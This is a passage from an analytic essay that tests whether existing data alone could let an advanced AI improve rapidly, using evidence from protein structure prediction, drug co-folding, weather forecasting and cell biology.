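- Scores for research judgment and other work without checkable answers begin to rise much faster at the same time as scores in mathematics and programming, with no matching rise in compute, data or research effort.
- A model without access to rewards, experiments or proof checkers keeps improving, and does so faster than a similar model that has them.

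These would favour the continuous view:

- Models become good at unfamiliar problems in different fields at different times, depending on what their developers trained them to do.
- A model reinvents a field that its developers removed from the training data, and its later progress stays on trend.

The last of these is close to what Ruthenis has said would falsify the binary view. It would be a fairer test if both sides agreed beforehand on the field, how much help the model may have, and how long to wait for an explosion. They would also have to agree on how large a change in growth counts, because a two- to threefold acceleration has already happened without settling the dispute.

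## Protein folding and what existing data determine

Premise 4 is about what a mind could learn if all experiments stopped, so the growth rates of today's systems cannot test it directly. Ruthenis offered Shah one piece of evidence for it. Programs had learned to predict protein folding better than the best hand-written methods could. Ruthenis thought this suggested that better algorithms were "already uniquely constrained by the extant data" and that people had been unable to find them.

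Extending this to all of science is a big step, and Ruthenis must first be right about protein folding. Researchers can check that in unusual detail because they have retrained a protein-folding program on small fractions of its data.

### When data determine an answer

Data determine an answer when every acceptable theory that fits them gives that answer. Which theories are acceptable, and so what the data determine, depends partly on what the theorist already knows. Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2 and 4, and the question is which number comes next. If each number is double the one before, the answer is 8. If the steps grow by one each time, it is 7. Both theories fit, so the numbers alone do not determine the answer. But someone who knows that the numbers count dividing bacteria would reject the second theory and settle on 8.

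Ruthenis's wording is stronger than the argument requires. Data seldom single out one algorithm, and several quite different programs now predict protein structures well. It would be enough for the argument if every good program predicted nearly the same structures.

Others worry that a shortage of data limits what better algorithms can achieve. Researchers can test Ruthenis's claim by improving the algorithm while keeping the data fixed, and the opposite claim by adding data while keeping the algorithm fixed. Drug companies did the latter when they trained a model called OpenFold3 on 20,167 private structures. According to Inc. Russia, this raised its success at predicting how drugs bind from about a third to over half. Both claims can be true of the same field, at different times or for different questions.

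### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 common kinds, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021 laboratories had done this for around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions with known amino acid sequences. A structure-prediction program uses a protein's sequence to predict where its atoms go.

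In one sense, existing knowledge determined proteins' shapes long before anyone could compute them. In the early 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme and found that it refolded by itself, so its sequence was enough to fix its shape. Physicists already knew the relevant laws. But a protein could take an astronomical number of shapes, and simulating its atoms until it folds is far too slow for most proteins. Ruthenis's argument therefore also requires that a mind be able to find a protein's shape with a realistic amount of computing, which Levin's universal search, for example, could not do.

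Evolution provides a shortcut. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein, and a program can line up these versions so that corresponding amino acids share a column. The result is called an alignment. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein, and a mutation replaces one of them with a larger one. The protein may then stop working unless the other becomes smaller. In Popular Science's *Meta’s AI could shake up how we study protein structures*, the researcher Alex Rives compares them to two puzzle pieces that have to fit together. Here is an invented alignment, reduced to the sizes of the amino acids at three positions:

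| Species | Position 12 | Position 57 | Position 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | large | small | small |
| Chicken | large | small | large |
| Trout | small | large | large |
| Yeast | small | large | small |

Positions 12 and 57 always change together, which suggests they touch, although 44 amino acids lie between them on the chain. Position 80 changes independently of both.

Four proteins are too few to be sure of this. If large and small were equally likely at every position, two unrelated positions would mirror each other in all four proteins one time in 16. A protein with 200 positions has 19,900 pairs, so more than 1,200 pairs would mirror each other by chance. With ten proteins, about 19 pairs would, and with twenty, probably none would. Real alignments need more sequences than this, because related species inherit many positions unchanged.

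### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, a neural network DeepMind built in 2020, learned to turn such clues into structures. It works on the alignment together with a table describing how each pair of amino acids relates in space. In each of 48 successive blocks, the network updates the table using the alignment and reinterprets the alignment using the table. Its designers also built in some geometry, such as the fact that two amino acids that are each 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from a third can be at most 10 ångströms apart. The last part of the network converts the table into a position and orientation for each amino acid. The program then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.

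DeepMind first trained the network to predict structures that laboratories had already solved, adjusting it to reduce its errors. It then used self-distillation, in which a network learns from its own predictions. A first version of AlphaFold 2 predicted structures for about 350,000 further sequences. DeepMind kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of three-quarters predicted and one-quarter experimental structures. The new network was given less of each alignment, so it could not easily reproduce the first network's predictions.

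Self-distillation made the predictions considerably more accurate without any new experiments, so it is a modest example of the autonomous learning that premise 3 describes. It was not fully autonomous, because the network had learned to estimate how accurate its predictions were by comparing them with real structures, and some of those structures remained in the training data.

The decisive test was CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. As CASP (2026) explains, the organisers find out which protein structures laboratories are about to solve and release only the sequences. Independent assessors then compare entrants' predictions with the experimental results. In the fourteenth round, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

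However, AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on its alignments. Its accuracy falls substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, not counting near-copies. Beyond about 100 sequences, adding more helps only a little.

### Training with a fraction of the structures

DeepMind did not publish the code for training AlphaFold 2, so Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues rebuilt the program and trained it from scratch (*OpenFold*, 2024). Their version is about as accurate as the original. *OpenProteinSet* (2023), their earlier paper on the training data, overlays the two programs' predictions for three proteins, which differ by only 0.24 to 0.31 ångströms. Such close agreement is what we would expect if the data determine the structures, but the two networks share a design and OpenFold trained partly on AlphaFold 2's predictions, so their results are not independent.

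Ahdritz and colleagues then tested how many known structures the network needed. They trained it on random samples of between 1,000 and 17,000 protein chains, out of about 132,000. They left out self-distillation, because predictions by a fully trained network would have leaked information from the excluded structures. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the distances between nearby parts of the backbone match the real ones. The test proteins came from CAMEO, a service that continuously evaluates prediction programs.

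| Protein chains used in training | Share of the full set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| about 132,000 | 100% | 0.83 at its peak |
| 10,000 | 7.6% | above 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.76% | 0.64 |

So the network lost very little accuracy when Ahdritz and colleagues removed more than nine-tenths of the structures. Even when trained on 1,000 chains, it scored above 0.62, the first AlphaFold's median score at CASP13 in 2018. The first AlphaFold was the best program in the world at the time and had trained on over 100,000 chains. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the new design made the program a hundred times more data-efficient.

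A random sample of 10,000 chains still contains most kinds of protein, so they also removed whole families of shapes. Biologists sort the compact units of proteins into about 1,400 topologies, which differ in how the chain winds through the structure, and group these into about 40 broader architectures. Ahdritz and colleagues set some topologies or architectures aside for testing and trained the network on all or part of the rest. These are the resulting scores on the CAMEO proteins:

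| Share of the remaining families kept | Topologies | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

Variety in the training data matters more than quantity. A network trained on 6,400 chains from a tenth of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 random chains. Still, the network did surprisingly well on shapes it had never seen. In the harshest test, one version was trained almost entirely on proteins made of coils and another almost entirely on proteins made of flat sheets. Both scored above 0.7 on proteins that contain a good deal of each, though each training set included a few examples of the other structure. According to Ahdritz and colleagues, the network seems to learn local patterns that recur in many proteins instead of memorising whole shapes.

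These results are good evidence for Ruthenis. Researchers had collected 10,000 structures by around 1999, so if structures were the only data that mattered, people missed a much better method for about twenty years.

### What the small runs still had

Sequence data mattered as well as structures. Every small run used complete modern alignments, which Ahdritz and colleagues had built from sequence databases they downloaded in December 2021 and January 2022. The largest of these databases holds about 2.2 billion sequences. A network trained on 1,000 structures could therefore still learn which positions change together from everything biologists had sequenced by then. Ahdritz and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 learns to predict structures from alignments, not from single sequences, and that the alignments already contain much of the structural information. Before AlphaFold, some programs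 had predicted structures from alignments without training on any known structures.

The comparison with the first AlphaFold is also shakier than it looks, because the two scores come from different test sets. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, ran several programs on both CAMEO and CASP14 proteins, and every one of these did worse on the CASP14 set:

| Program | CAMEO | CASP14 | Difference |
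|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.893 | 0.856 | 0.037 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | 0.893 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| SimpleFold, largest version | 0.852 | 0.747 | 0.105 |
| ESMFold | 0.871 | 0.725 | 0.146 |

When trained on 1,000 chains, OpenFold led the first AlphaFold by 0.02, which is smaller than any of these differences. If the CASP13 proteins were harder than the CAMEO ones to a similar degree, the first AlphaFold would have scored higher on the same test. The hundredfold gain in efficiency is therefore uncertain. The comparison between 10,000 chains and the full set doesn't have this problem, because both networks were tested on the same proteins.

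Another problem with the experiment is that the runs were short. Most lasted about 7,000 steps, while full training takes more than 75,000. At roughly 130 samples a step, a network given 10,000 chains had trained on each about 90 times by the end of such a run, while a network given all the chains had trained on each only about seven times and may have had much more left to learn from them. Fully trained, OpenFold scores 0.902, well above the 0.83 in the comparison. The short runs also failed to learn some rarer structural elements. So the experiment shows that 10,000 structures are enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but leaves open whether they are enough to match it.

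Small differences between runs can also be due to chance. In *OpenProteinSet*, Ahdritz and colleagues trained 15 networks that differed only in their random starting points and other chance factors. After 10,000 steps, their scores ranged from 0.848 to 0.881, a wider gap than that between 0.81 and 0.83. These networks scored higher overall than the earlier ones, so only the spread is comparable. The true benefit of the extra structures could therefore be somewhat larger or smaller than it appears.

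### Sequences from soil and seawater

Many of the sequences in the alignments were new. Since the 2000s, biologists have increasingly sequenced all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents at once. This method, called metagenomics, has revealed huge numbers of proteins from microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, the computational biologist Martin Steinegger suggested that DeepMind use what is now called the Big Fantastic Database, which is rich in metagenomic sequences.

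DeepMind measured how much the metagenomic sequences helped by predicting the CASP14 proteins again without the two databases that contained most of them. It scored accuracy out of 100, based on how closely the predicted chain followed the real one.

| Databases removed | Average loss in points |
|---|---|
| Big Fantastic Database | 0.4 |
| MGnify | 0.7 |
| Both | 6.1 |

The two databases overlap, so each can largely replace the other. Removing both had little effect on the scores of most proteins but lowered a few by more than 20 points, mainly for proteins with few relatives in the older databases. For comparison, AlphaFold 2 scores about four points higher than RoseTTAFold2, a strong later model, on the CASP14 proteins that Wang and colleagues used.

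The loss of 6.1 points is a rough estimate of what the new sequences contributed. DeepMind removed them at the prediction stage, from a network that had trained with them. A network trained without them might have learned to manage with fewer sequences, or it might have learned less. The Big Fantastic Database also includes sequences from ordinary collections, so the figure does not measure the contribution of metagenomics alone.

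But the history of alignments differs from the one Ruthenis suggests. By the 1990s, researchers had thought of inferring contacts from positions that change together. As Ahdritz and colleagues describe, they had too few sequences to make the idea work, and some of the first successes came only after cheaper sequencing had greatly enlarged the databases. Much of the data they lacked for two decades came from biologists who were not trying to predict structures. More thought could not have replaced those biologists' samples unless someone had found a far better way to predict folding from physics.

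### How people found the design

Ruthenis's claim that people could not find better algorithms is true only of algorithms written by hand. People designed AlphaFold 2. They chose how the alignment and the table of pairs would exchange information, built in the geometry of triangles and devised the training. DeepMind removed components one at a time and found that many contributed to the accuracy. The system, a narrow AI, learned the details from data. This is the feedback loop that Shah said was already running.

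The designers also had plenty of outside feedback. CASP had been running every two years since 1994, and DeepMind replaced its 2018 program with a completely different one for 2020. In *What’s next for AlphaFold* (Heaven, 2025), John Jumper, who led the work, credits much of the success to an early prototype that gave "wrong answers at incredible speed". The team could test ideas quickly, which let it try adventurous ones. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, says in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026) that DeepMind chose the problem because it could show clearly, to itself and the world, whether it had succeeded.

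Ruthenis could reply that most of this feedback did not require new experiments. A researcher can hide some of the known structures, predict them and check the predictions against them. A mind that lost access to every laboratory in 2018 could have tested its designs in the same way. So existing data can provide external feedback on a theory as well as the material for it.

That defends premise 4 well but somewhat weakens premise 3, since the mind would be checking its ideas against recorded facts instead of by thought alone. Checking ideas this way also limits the speed of the loop, because a new network has to be trained before anyone can see how well it works. Training OpenFold takes about 50,000 hours on one graphics chip, or 47 days on the 44 chips that Ahdritz and colleagues used. It reaches about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 hours, or a day and a half on the same chips. A mind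 that thought a million times faster than people would still have to wait for each of these runs, unless it had many more chips or could predict the results.

### Learning from predicted structures

If existing data still determine much better predictions, training larger networks on far more predicted structures might be one way to extract them. This extends self-distillation and requires no new experiments. Two projects tried it on a large scale in 2025.

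Wang and colleagues tested whether protein prediction needs AlphaFold 2's specialised parts. Their program, SimpleFold, is a general-purpose transformer that uses neither alignments nor the table of pairs. A language model trained on protein sequences supplies the evolutionary information instead. The largest version was trained on about 160,000 experimental structures and almost 9 million predicted ones, many of them by AlphaFold 2. SimpleFold generally improved as the network and the training set grew. It learned most of the task from examples, without built-in knowledge of geometry, but even the largest version remained less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on both test sets.

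In *SeedFold*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) kept most of the specialised design and enlarged it. They trained on 26.5 million structures, 147 times the number of experimental structures they had. On single proteins, their program scored 0.8889, compared with 0.88 for AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024. Because the second figure is rounded, the gain is between about 0.004 and 0.014, and it includes the effect of a wider network. Doubling the network's width gave the largest improvement, and doubling it again gave a smaller one.

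The predicted structures were still useful. When Zhou and colleagues removed them partway through training, accuracy on single proteins fell immediately. A larger and less specialised network probably needs them to learn what AlphaFold 2's designers built in. But the predicted structures helped far more to reach the existing standard than to exceed it.

This is a real case of AI learning from AI predictions, so it provides evidence about how strong such a loop can be. The first round of self-distillation improved AlphaFold 2 considerably, but a much larger supply of predictions later added very little. Neither project repeated the cycle many times with its own improved predictions, so these results don't determine the gain, though they suggest it was well below 1 by 2025.

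The slowdown has two possible explanations. A good network may already be able to work out nearly everything in the predictions from the alignments and experimental structures. Or single-protein prediction may already be so accurate that little improvement is possible, because no program can match experimental structures much more closely than repeated experiments on the same protein match each other.

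### Single proteins after CASP17

Results from CASP support the second explanation for most proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the entrants of 2024 did not miss the overall fold of a single target, and calls the prediction of single-domain folds (a domain is a unit that folds on its own) nearly solved. Truncated sequences, irregular stretches and shapes that depend on a neighbouring chain still caused difficulties. CASP describes the 2024 results as a possible plateau, and lists other weaknesses:

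- proteins embedded in membranes
- proteins with few known relatives, including many from viruses and parasites
- proteins and complexes with more than 1,000 amino acids.

The organisers chose the targets for CASP17, in 2026, partly to encourage progress on these. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in single-protein prediction. Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their candidates. It relies on more data and a combination of existing methods, as one would expect if nobody has found a much better algorithm. The ranking compares the system only with its rivals and doesn't measure how far the field has moved since 2024. CASP counts 31 protein targets in the main release, including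 both single chains and complexes, so one or two unusual proteins could affect the rankings.

For a protein with few relatives, the sequence and the laws of physics presumably still determine the shape in most cases, so a better program might predict it from existing data. The exceptions include proteins that switch between two shapes, for which there is more than one right answer. AlphaFold 2's difficulty with alignments of few sequences shows only that this program needs more information than those alignments contain.

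### General-purpose models on the same problem

Ruthenis's argument is about a general mind that works things out for itself, and today's general-purpose models can attempt protein folding. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) tested 12 coding agents on proteins from CASP16. The agents could write and run programs within a time limit, but could not use neural networks such as AlphaFold. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 points out of 100 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. The agents came near AlphaFold 3 when they had a closely related structure to copy from, but scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 when a search found no such structure.

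The agents also had trouble telling whether they were making progress. Zheng tested whether standard software for estimating a structure's energy could pick the better of two attempts by the same agent, and it did only slightly better than guessing. An agent that cannot tell good attempts from bad ones gains little from making more, which is a practical form of the difficulty with premise 3.

OpenAI found a similar weakness with no databases involved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design new proteins using only reasoning and code, and that matched specialised programs on most of the tasks. Predicting a complete structure was an exception. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above about 0.5 usually means that the overall fold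 is right:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's internal research model | 0.38 |
| ESMFold2, a specialised program | 0.93 |

The scores are rising quickly, but all three general models are still far from the specialised one.

Neither test is quite fair to Ruthenis, who claims that a strong enough mind could find a better algorithm, not that it could fold each protein in its head. A closer test would give an agent the sequences and structures available in 2018, as much computing power as DeepMind used, and permission to train its own networks. The agent's developers would have to remove every description of AlphaFold from its training data, much as Shah suggested removing a whole field. If the agent then reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy sooner than DeepMind's researchers did, that would be evidence that a general system can exploit existing data faster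 than people can.

### How much of premise 4 survives

For single proteins with many known relatives, a modest version of premise 4 is true. By 2018, the existing structures and sequences were enough to build a far better method than anyone had, without new experiments. The OpenFold runs suggest that the structures alone had been nearly enough for much longer.

It is harder to say how much time a better mind could have saved, but it would probably have been several years for well-studied protein families and less for those that depended on the metagenomic databases. A better mind would still have needed alignments with enough sequences, which for many proteins did not exist until the 2010s. It would also have needed computing power. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 cores of its specialised chips, which nobody could have bought in 1999. A brilliant designer might have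 managed with less computing power, but would still have lacked the sequences for many proteins.

Such an opportunity can also run out. In 2018 the best program fell far short of what the data allowed, but within two years AlphaFold 2 had closed most of that gap for single proteins. SeedFold, trained on 26.5 million structures, scored only about a hundredth higher than AlphaFold 3. A superintelligence working on this problem today with no new data would have much less left to discover than in 2018. To sustain the rapid growth that Ruthenis expects, it would have to keep finding other problems where people had collected the necessary data but overlooked the answer.

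## Problems that existing data do not settle

Protein folding was a favourable case for premise 4 because biologists had spent decades collecting sequences and structures before anyone knew how to make full use of them. Few fields have such an archive. Even within protein science, some closely related problems have turned out to be much harder, and it isn't always clear whether solving them requires more data or a better idea.

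### Proteins that switch folds

Some proteins can fold into two quite different shapes. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH is a pair of coils, but it refolds into a sheet when RfaH binds a certain enzyme and a certain stretch of DNA. Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, estimate that perhaps 4% to 5% of proteins switch folds.

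Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 proteins known to switch between two folds. In more than 280,000 predictions, AlphaFold produced both folds for only 32 of the proteins (35%), although most of these folds had probably been in its training data. They then tested seven fold-switching proteins whose second fold was too recent to have been in the training data. AlphaFold produced the second fold for only one of them in about 280,000 more predictions.

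That looks like memorisation, but seven proteins are too few to prove it. If the true success rate were still 35%, AlphaFold would get at most one of the seven right 23% of the time. Other tests are more convincing. AlphaFold 2 produced the second fold of several proteins from a single sequence, without an alignment, so it had probably memorised those folds. Lee and Porter also describe CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé retrained after removing proteins' alternative shapes from the data. CFold still predicted 57% of the removed shapes, but its successes involved small or moderate movements, and it consistently failed on fold switchers.

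Predicting both folds of these proteins may not require more data. Another method had found traces of both folds in the alignments of 56 switchers, and AlphaFold 2 missed 35 of these. Ruthenis would expect the program to fail to use clues that exist, though nobody has shown that these clues are complete enough to build the second fold. Simulating the physics is another option, but switching usually takes a second or more, and simulating even a hundred microseconds is often impractical.

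In *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space*, Chakravarty, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out that a protein's shape can also depend on acidity, on calcium or on which other molecules are nearby. A program that receives only the sequence has none of this information. The public archive of structures supplies little of it, because it consists mostly of shapes stable enough to study easily.

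### Small molecules in protein pockets

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together, a method called co-folding. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four such programs on Runs N' Poses, a set of 2,600 protein–molecule complexes that laboratories released after the programs' training data ended. They compared each complex with the most similar one in the training data, judging similarity by the pocket and the way the molecule sat in it. The less a complex resembled its closest match, the less often the programs placed the molecule correctly. Deep Origin (2026), which sells a rival method, reports that the success rate drops from 75–88% on familiar complexes to under 25% on unfamiliar ones.

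All four programs modelled the pocket well in about nine cases out of ten, but often still put the molecule in the wrong position. On familiar complexes, Škrinjar and colleagues could come close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy just by copying the molecule's position from the most similar known complex. They suggest that folding was easier because alignments contain clues to which amino acids touch, while a newly invented drug has no such evolutionary record.

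Matthew Masters and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 3 had learned why molecules bind to proteins. *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, by Walters, describes how they replaced every amino acid near a bound molecule with either the smallest kind, which removes the pocket, or a bulky kind, which fills it. In a real protein, these changes should dislodge the molecule, but AlphaFold 3 still put it within about 2 ångströms of its original position. They tested only three proteins.

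A larger test was more favourable. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with unpublished crystal structures of 551 molecules bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Of these, 489 were clear enough to score. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a conventional physics-based program placed 40%. Molecules unlike any in the training data were no harder to place than the rest.

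However, up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 molecules were already public when the programs' training data ended. The test therefore shows that co-folding can handle new molecules in a well-studied pocket, which is useful to drug developers but easier than handling a new pocket. The programs also seem to have found the right positions without modelling the physics. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop of the protein had swung open, yet it often placed a molecule correctly when it got the surrounding protein wrong.

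Predicting how strongly a molecule binds is a separate problem, and programs can appear to solve it by a shortcut. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a model that was given information about the protein but none about the drug. Its predictions correlated with measured strength at about 0.65 when the test included familiar protein families, and at most 0.33 when it didn't. The model had mainly learned which families tend to bind strongly.

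A mind working without a laboratory would also have to know which of its predictions to trust. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) examined seven programs that had each made 25 predictions per complex. When some of the 25 were right and others wrong, choosing the one with the highest confidence score succeeded 60.4% of the time, and choosing at random succeeded 58.6% of the time. Agreement among the 25 predictions was a better guide to which complexes a program had got right. Given one complex that the program had got right and one it had got wrong, agreement identified the right one 87% of the time, compared with 76% for confidence. So a system can learn something about its own reliability without an experiment, though agreement, as in majority voting, can't reveal an error that the predictions share.

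### More structures or better methods

If a lack of data is the main obstacle, new structures should help, but the evidence is mixed. Boltz-2 had over 25,000 more public structures to train on than its predecessor, but was no better at predicting complexes unlike its training data. On the other hand, programs do better on molecules with more than a hundred close relatives in the archive, and drug companies' private structures improved OpenFold3.

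Better methods might also get more out of the existing data. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, announced in February that its program IsoDDE had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses (50% against 23.3%, according to Clinical Laboratory International). The company has not explained how the program works or exactly what data it used. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data played an essential part and expects many improvements from data that are already available. His view is a small-scale version of premise 4. But other programs have yet to match IsoDDE. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) gives success rates of 16% to 29% for four of them on a similar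 set of unfamiliar complexes.

Physics may make up for some of the missing examples. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional program the protein's true shape, it did about as well on unfamiliar complexes as on familiar ones. Deep Origin says that its program, which combines physics with machine learning, places 80% of molecules correctly on data from the OpenBind project, compared with 4% to 28% for co-folding programs. These figures come from a vendor, but they suggest how much the co-folding programs depended on Mac1 being familiar.

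OpenBind is a British-led effort to collect the missing structures. Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026) reports that the project made 800 measurements in its first seven months, which used to take years. The University of Oxford says the release covers 699 compounds, all bound to a protein from one virus. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, gives the project's goal as 500,000 structures in five years. At the pace of the first release, that would take about 365 years, so OpenBind would have to work about 70 times faster. Automation might achieve this. A cleverer mind could reduce the number of structures needed by choosing the most informative ones, but somebody would still have to grow the crystals.

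### Weather forecasts and cells

Weather forecasting is close to the ideal case for premise 4. Forecasters traditionally simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GraphCast, a network they had trained on 39 years of archived weather. It beat the leading physical forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European forecasting centre has run its own learned model alongside its physical one since February 2025. The archive evidently contained enough information for better forecasts than the physical models made. But forecasters had used a physical model to fill the gaps between observations in the archive, so GraphCast also benefited from decades of theory.

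Existing data is less helpful for predicting kinds of events it doesn't contain. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all tropical cyclones above category 2 from a forecasting network's training data, and the network then badly underestimated category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the network could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

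Forecasters also need fresh measurements, however good their theory is, because no mind could deduce today's weather in enough detail from old records. If errors in a forecast doubled every two days, forecasters would have to measure today's weather 32 times as accurately to predict ten days further ahead with the same accuracy.

Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes has gone much less well. Biologists have recorded gene activity in many millions of cells, and several groups have trained large networks on these records. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. In one test, the models learned from experiments that boosted 100 genes one at a time and 62 pairs of genes together, then predicted the effects of boosting 62 new pairs. None of the deep models did better than a simple method that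 just combined the separate effects of the two genes. If boosting one gene doubles the activity of some third gene, and boosting another triples it, this method predicts that boosting both will raise it sixfold.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also found that training on records of undisturbed cells hardly helped, while training on other experiments that altered genes did. This suggests that the archive is large but contains the wrong kind of data. If two genes are usually active together, either one may control the other, or a third may control both. Biologists can tell these cases apart by changing one gene and watching the other.

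Researchers have since made some progress, but they disagree about how much. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released State, a model trained on more than 100 million cells exposed to drugs or genetic changes, and reported that it did better than simple methods. However, State mainly predicts how a change that biologists have already tried will affect a different type of cell, which is probably easier than predicting the effect of an untried change. Later that year, Henry Miller and colleagues argued that the usual scores partly explained the earlier failures. Most genes hardly respond to any given change, so a method that always predicts the average response loses few points. With better-calibrated scores, deep models beat methods that ignore which gene the biologists had changed.

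### An enzyme system of unknown function

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. That is nearly 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years of one person working full-time. Nobody yet knew in early October what the system did, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

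Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. The match would support premise 4 only if the two groups worked independently, because then both would have reached the same answer from the databases.

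In the history of CRISPR, a database search suggested a hypothesis that experiments then had to test. In 1987 Japanese biologists noticed an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and others compared the DNA between such repeats with public databases, found that some of it matched viruses, and guessed that the pattern was part of an immune system. Two years later, experiments on bacteria used to make yogurt confirmed the guess. A faster mind might have made the guess before 2005, but only once the databases held enough viral DNA, and it would still have needed the experiments to be sure.

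### "That Alien Message"

In his 2008 story "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky argued that a fast mind could infer far more from limited data than people imagine. In the story, the stars begin to blink in a code that carries pictures from another world. Years pass between pictures, and a humanity much cleverer than today's studies each one thoroughly. People work out the physics of the senders' world and take control of that world before the senders, who think far more slowly, suspect anything. An AI that thought much faster than we do would be in the position of the people in the story. Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence with a webcam would have come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

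A few observations can be enough to work out a physical law. Suppose a webcam takes a picture every tenth of a second, starting when a ball is dropped. The ball has fallen 4.9 centimetres by the second picture, 19.6 by the third and 44.1 by the fourth. These distances are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9, so the distance grows with the square of the time. An observer who had never heard of gravity could work out from these four pictures that the ball accelerates at a steady 9.8 metres per second every second, and could then predict other falls. A single picture contains millions of bits, and in principle far fewer can be enough to identify a theory. One yes-or-no observation, which provides at most one bit, can rule out half of a set of equally likely theories, so 20 well-chosen observations can pick out one theory in a million.

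But an observation can't rule out any of the remaining theories if they all predict it. Newton's theory and general relativity give predictions for the falling ball that differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over 44 centimetres that is less than a millionth of a millimetre, far too little for a webcam to detect. No amount of thought about these four pictures could establish which theory was right. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would have relativity in mind as a hypothesis. Premise 4 requires more, because a mind that builds on its own conclusions has to know which of them are true.

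### When several theories fit

Philosophers call it underdetermination when rival theories fit all the available data. Sometimes a better mind can find old data that separate them. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit, known since 1859. A cleverer physicist might have had the theory, and good evidence for it, decades earlier. But general relativity also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight twice as much as a Newtonian calculation suggested, and astronomers had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to test that.

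Medical researchers often have to wait much longer. By the 1990s, large surveys had found that women who took hormones after the menopause had less heart disease. The surveys fitted two explanations: the hormones protected the women, or healthier women were more likely to take hormones. Researchers then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to take either hormones or a placebo. When they stopped the trial in 2002, after about five years, the women on hormones had had slightly more heart disease.

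In 2008, however, Miguel Hernán and colleagues got more out of the old data by reanalysing one of the surveys as if it had been a trial. Their results came much closer to the real trial's. A more intelligent analyst might have done this in the 1990s, but Hernán and colleagues already knew the trial's result when they chose their method. Without that result, they would have had several reasonable analyses with different answers and no sure way to choose between them.

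### What a much faster mind would gain

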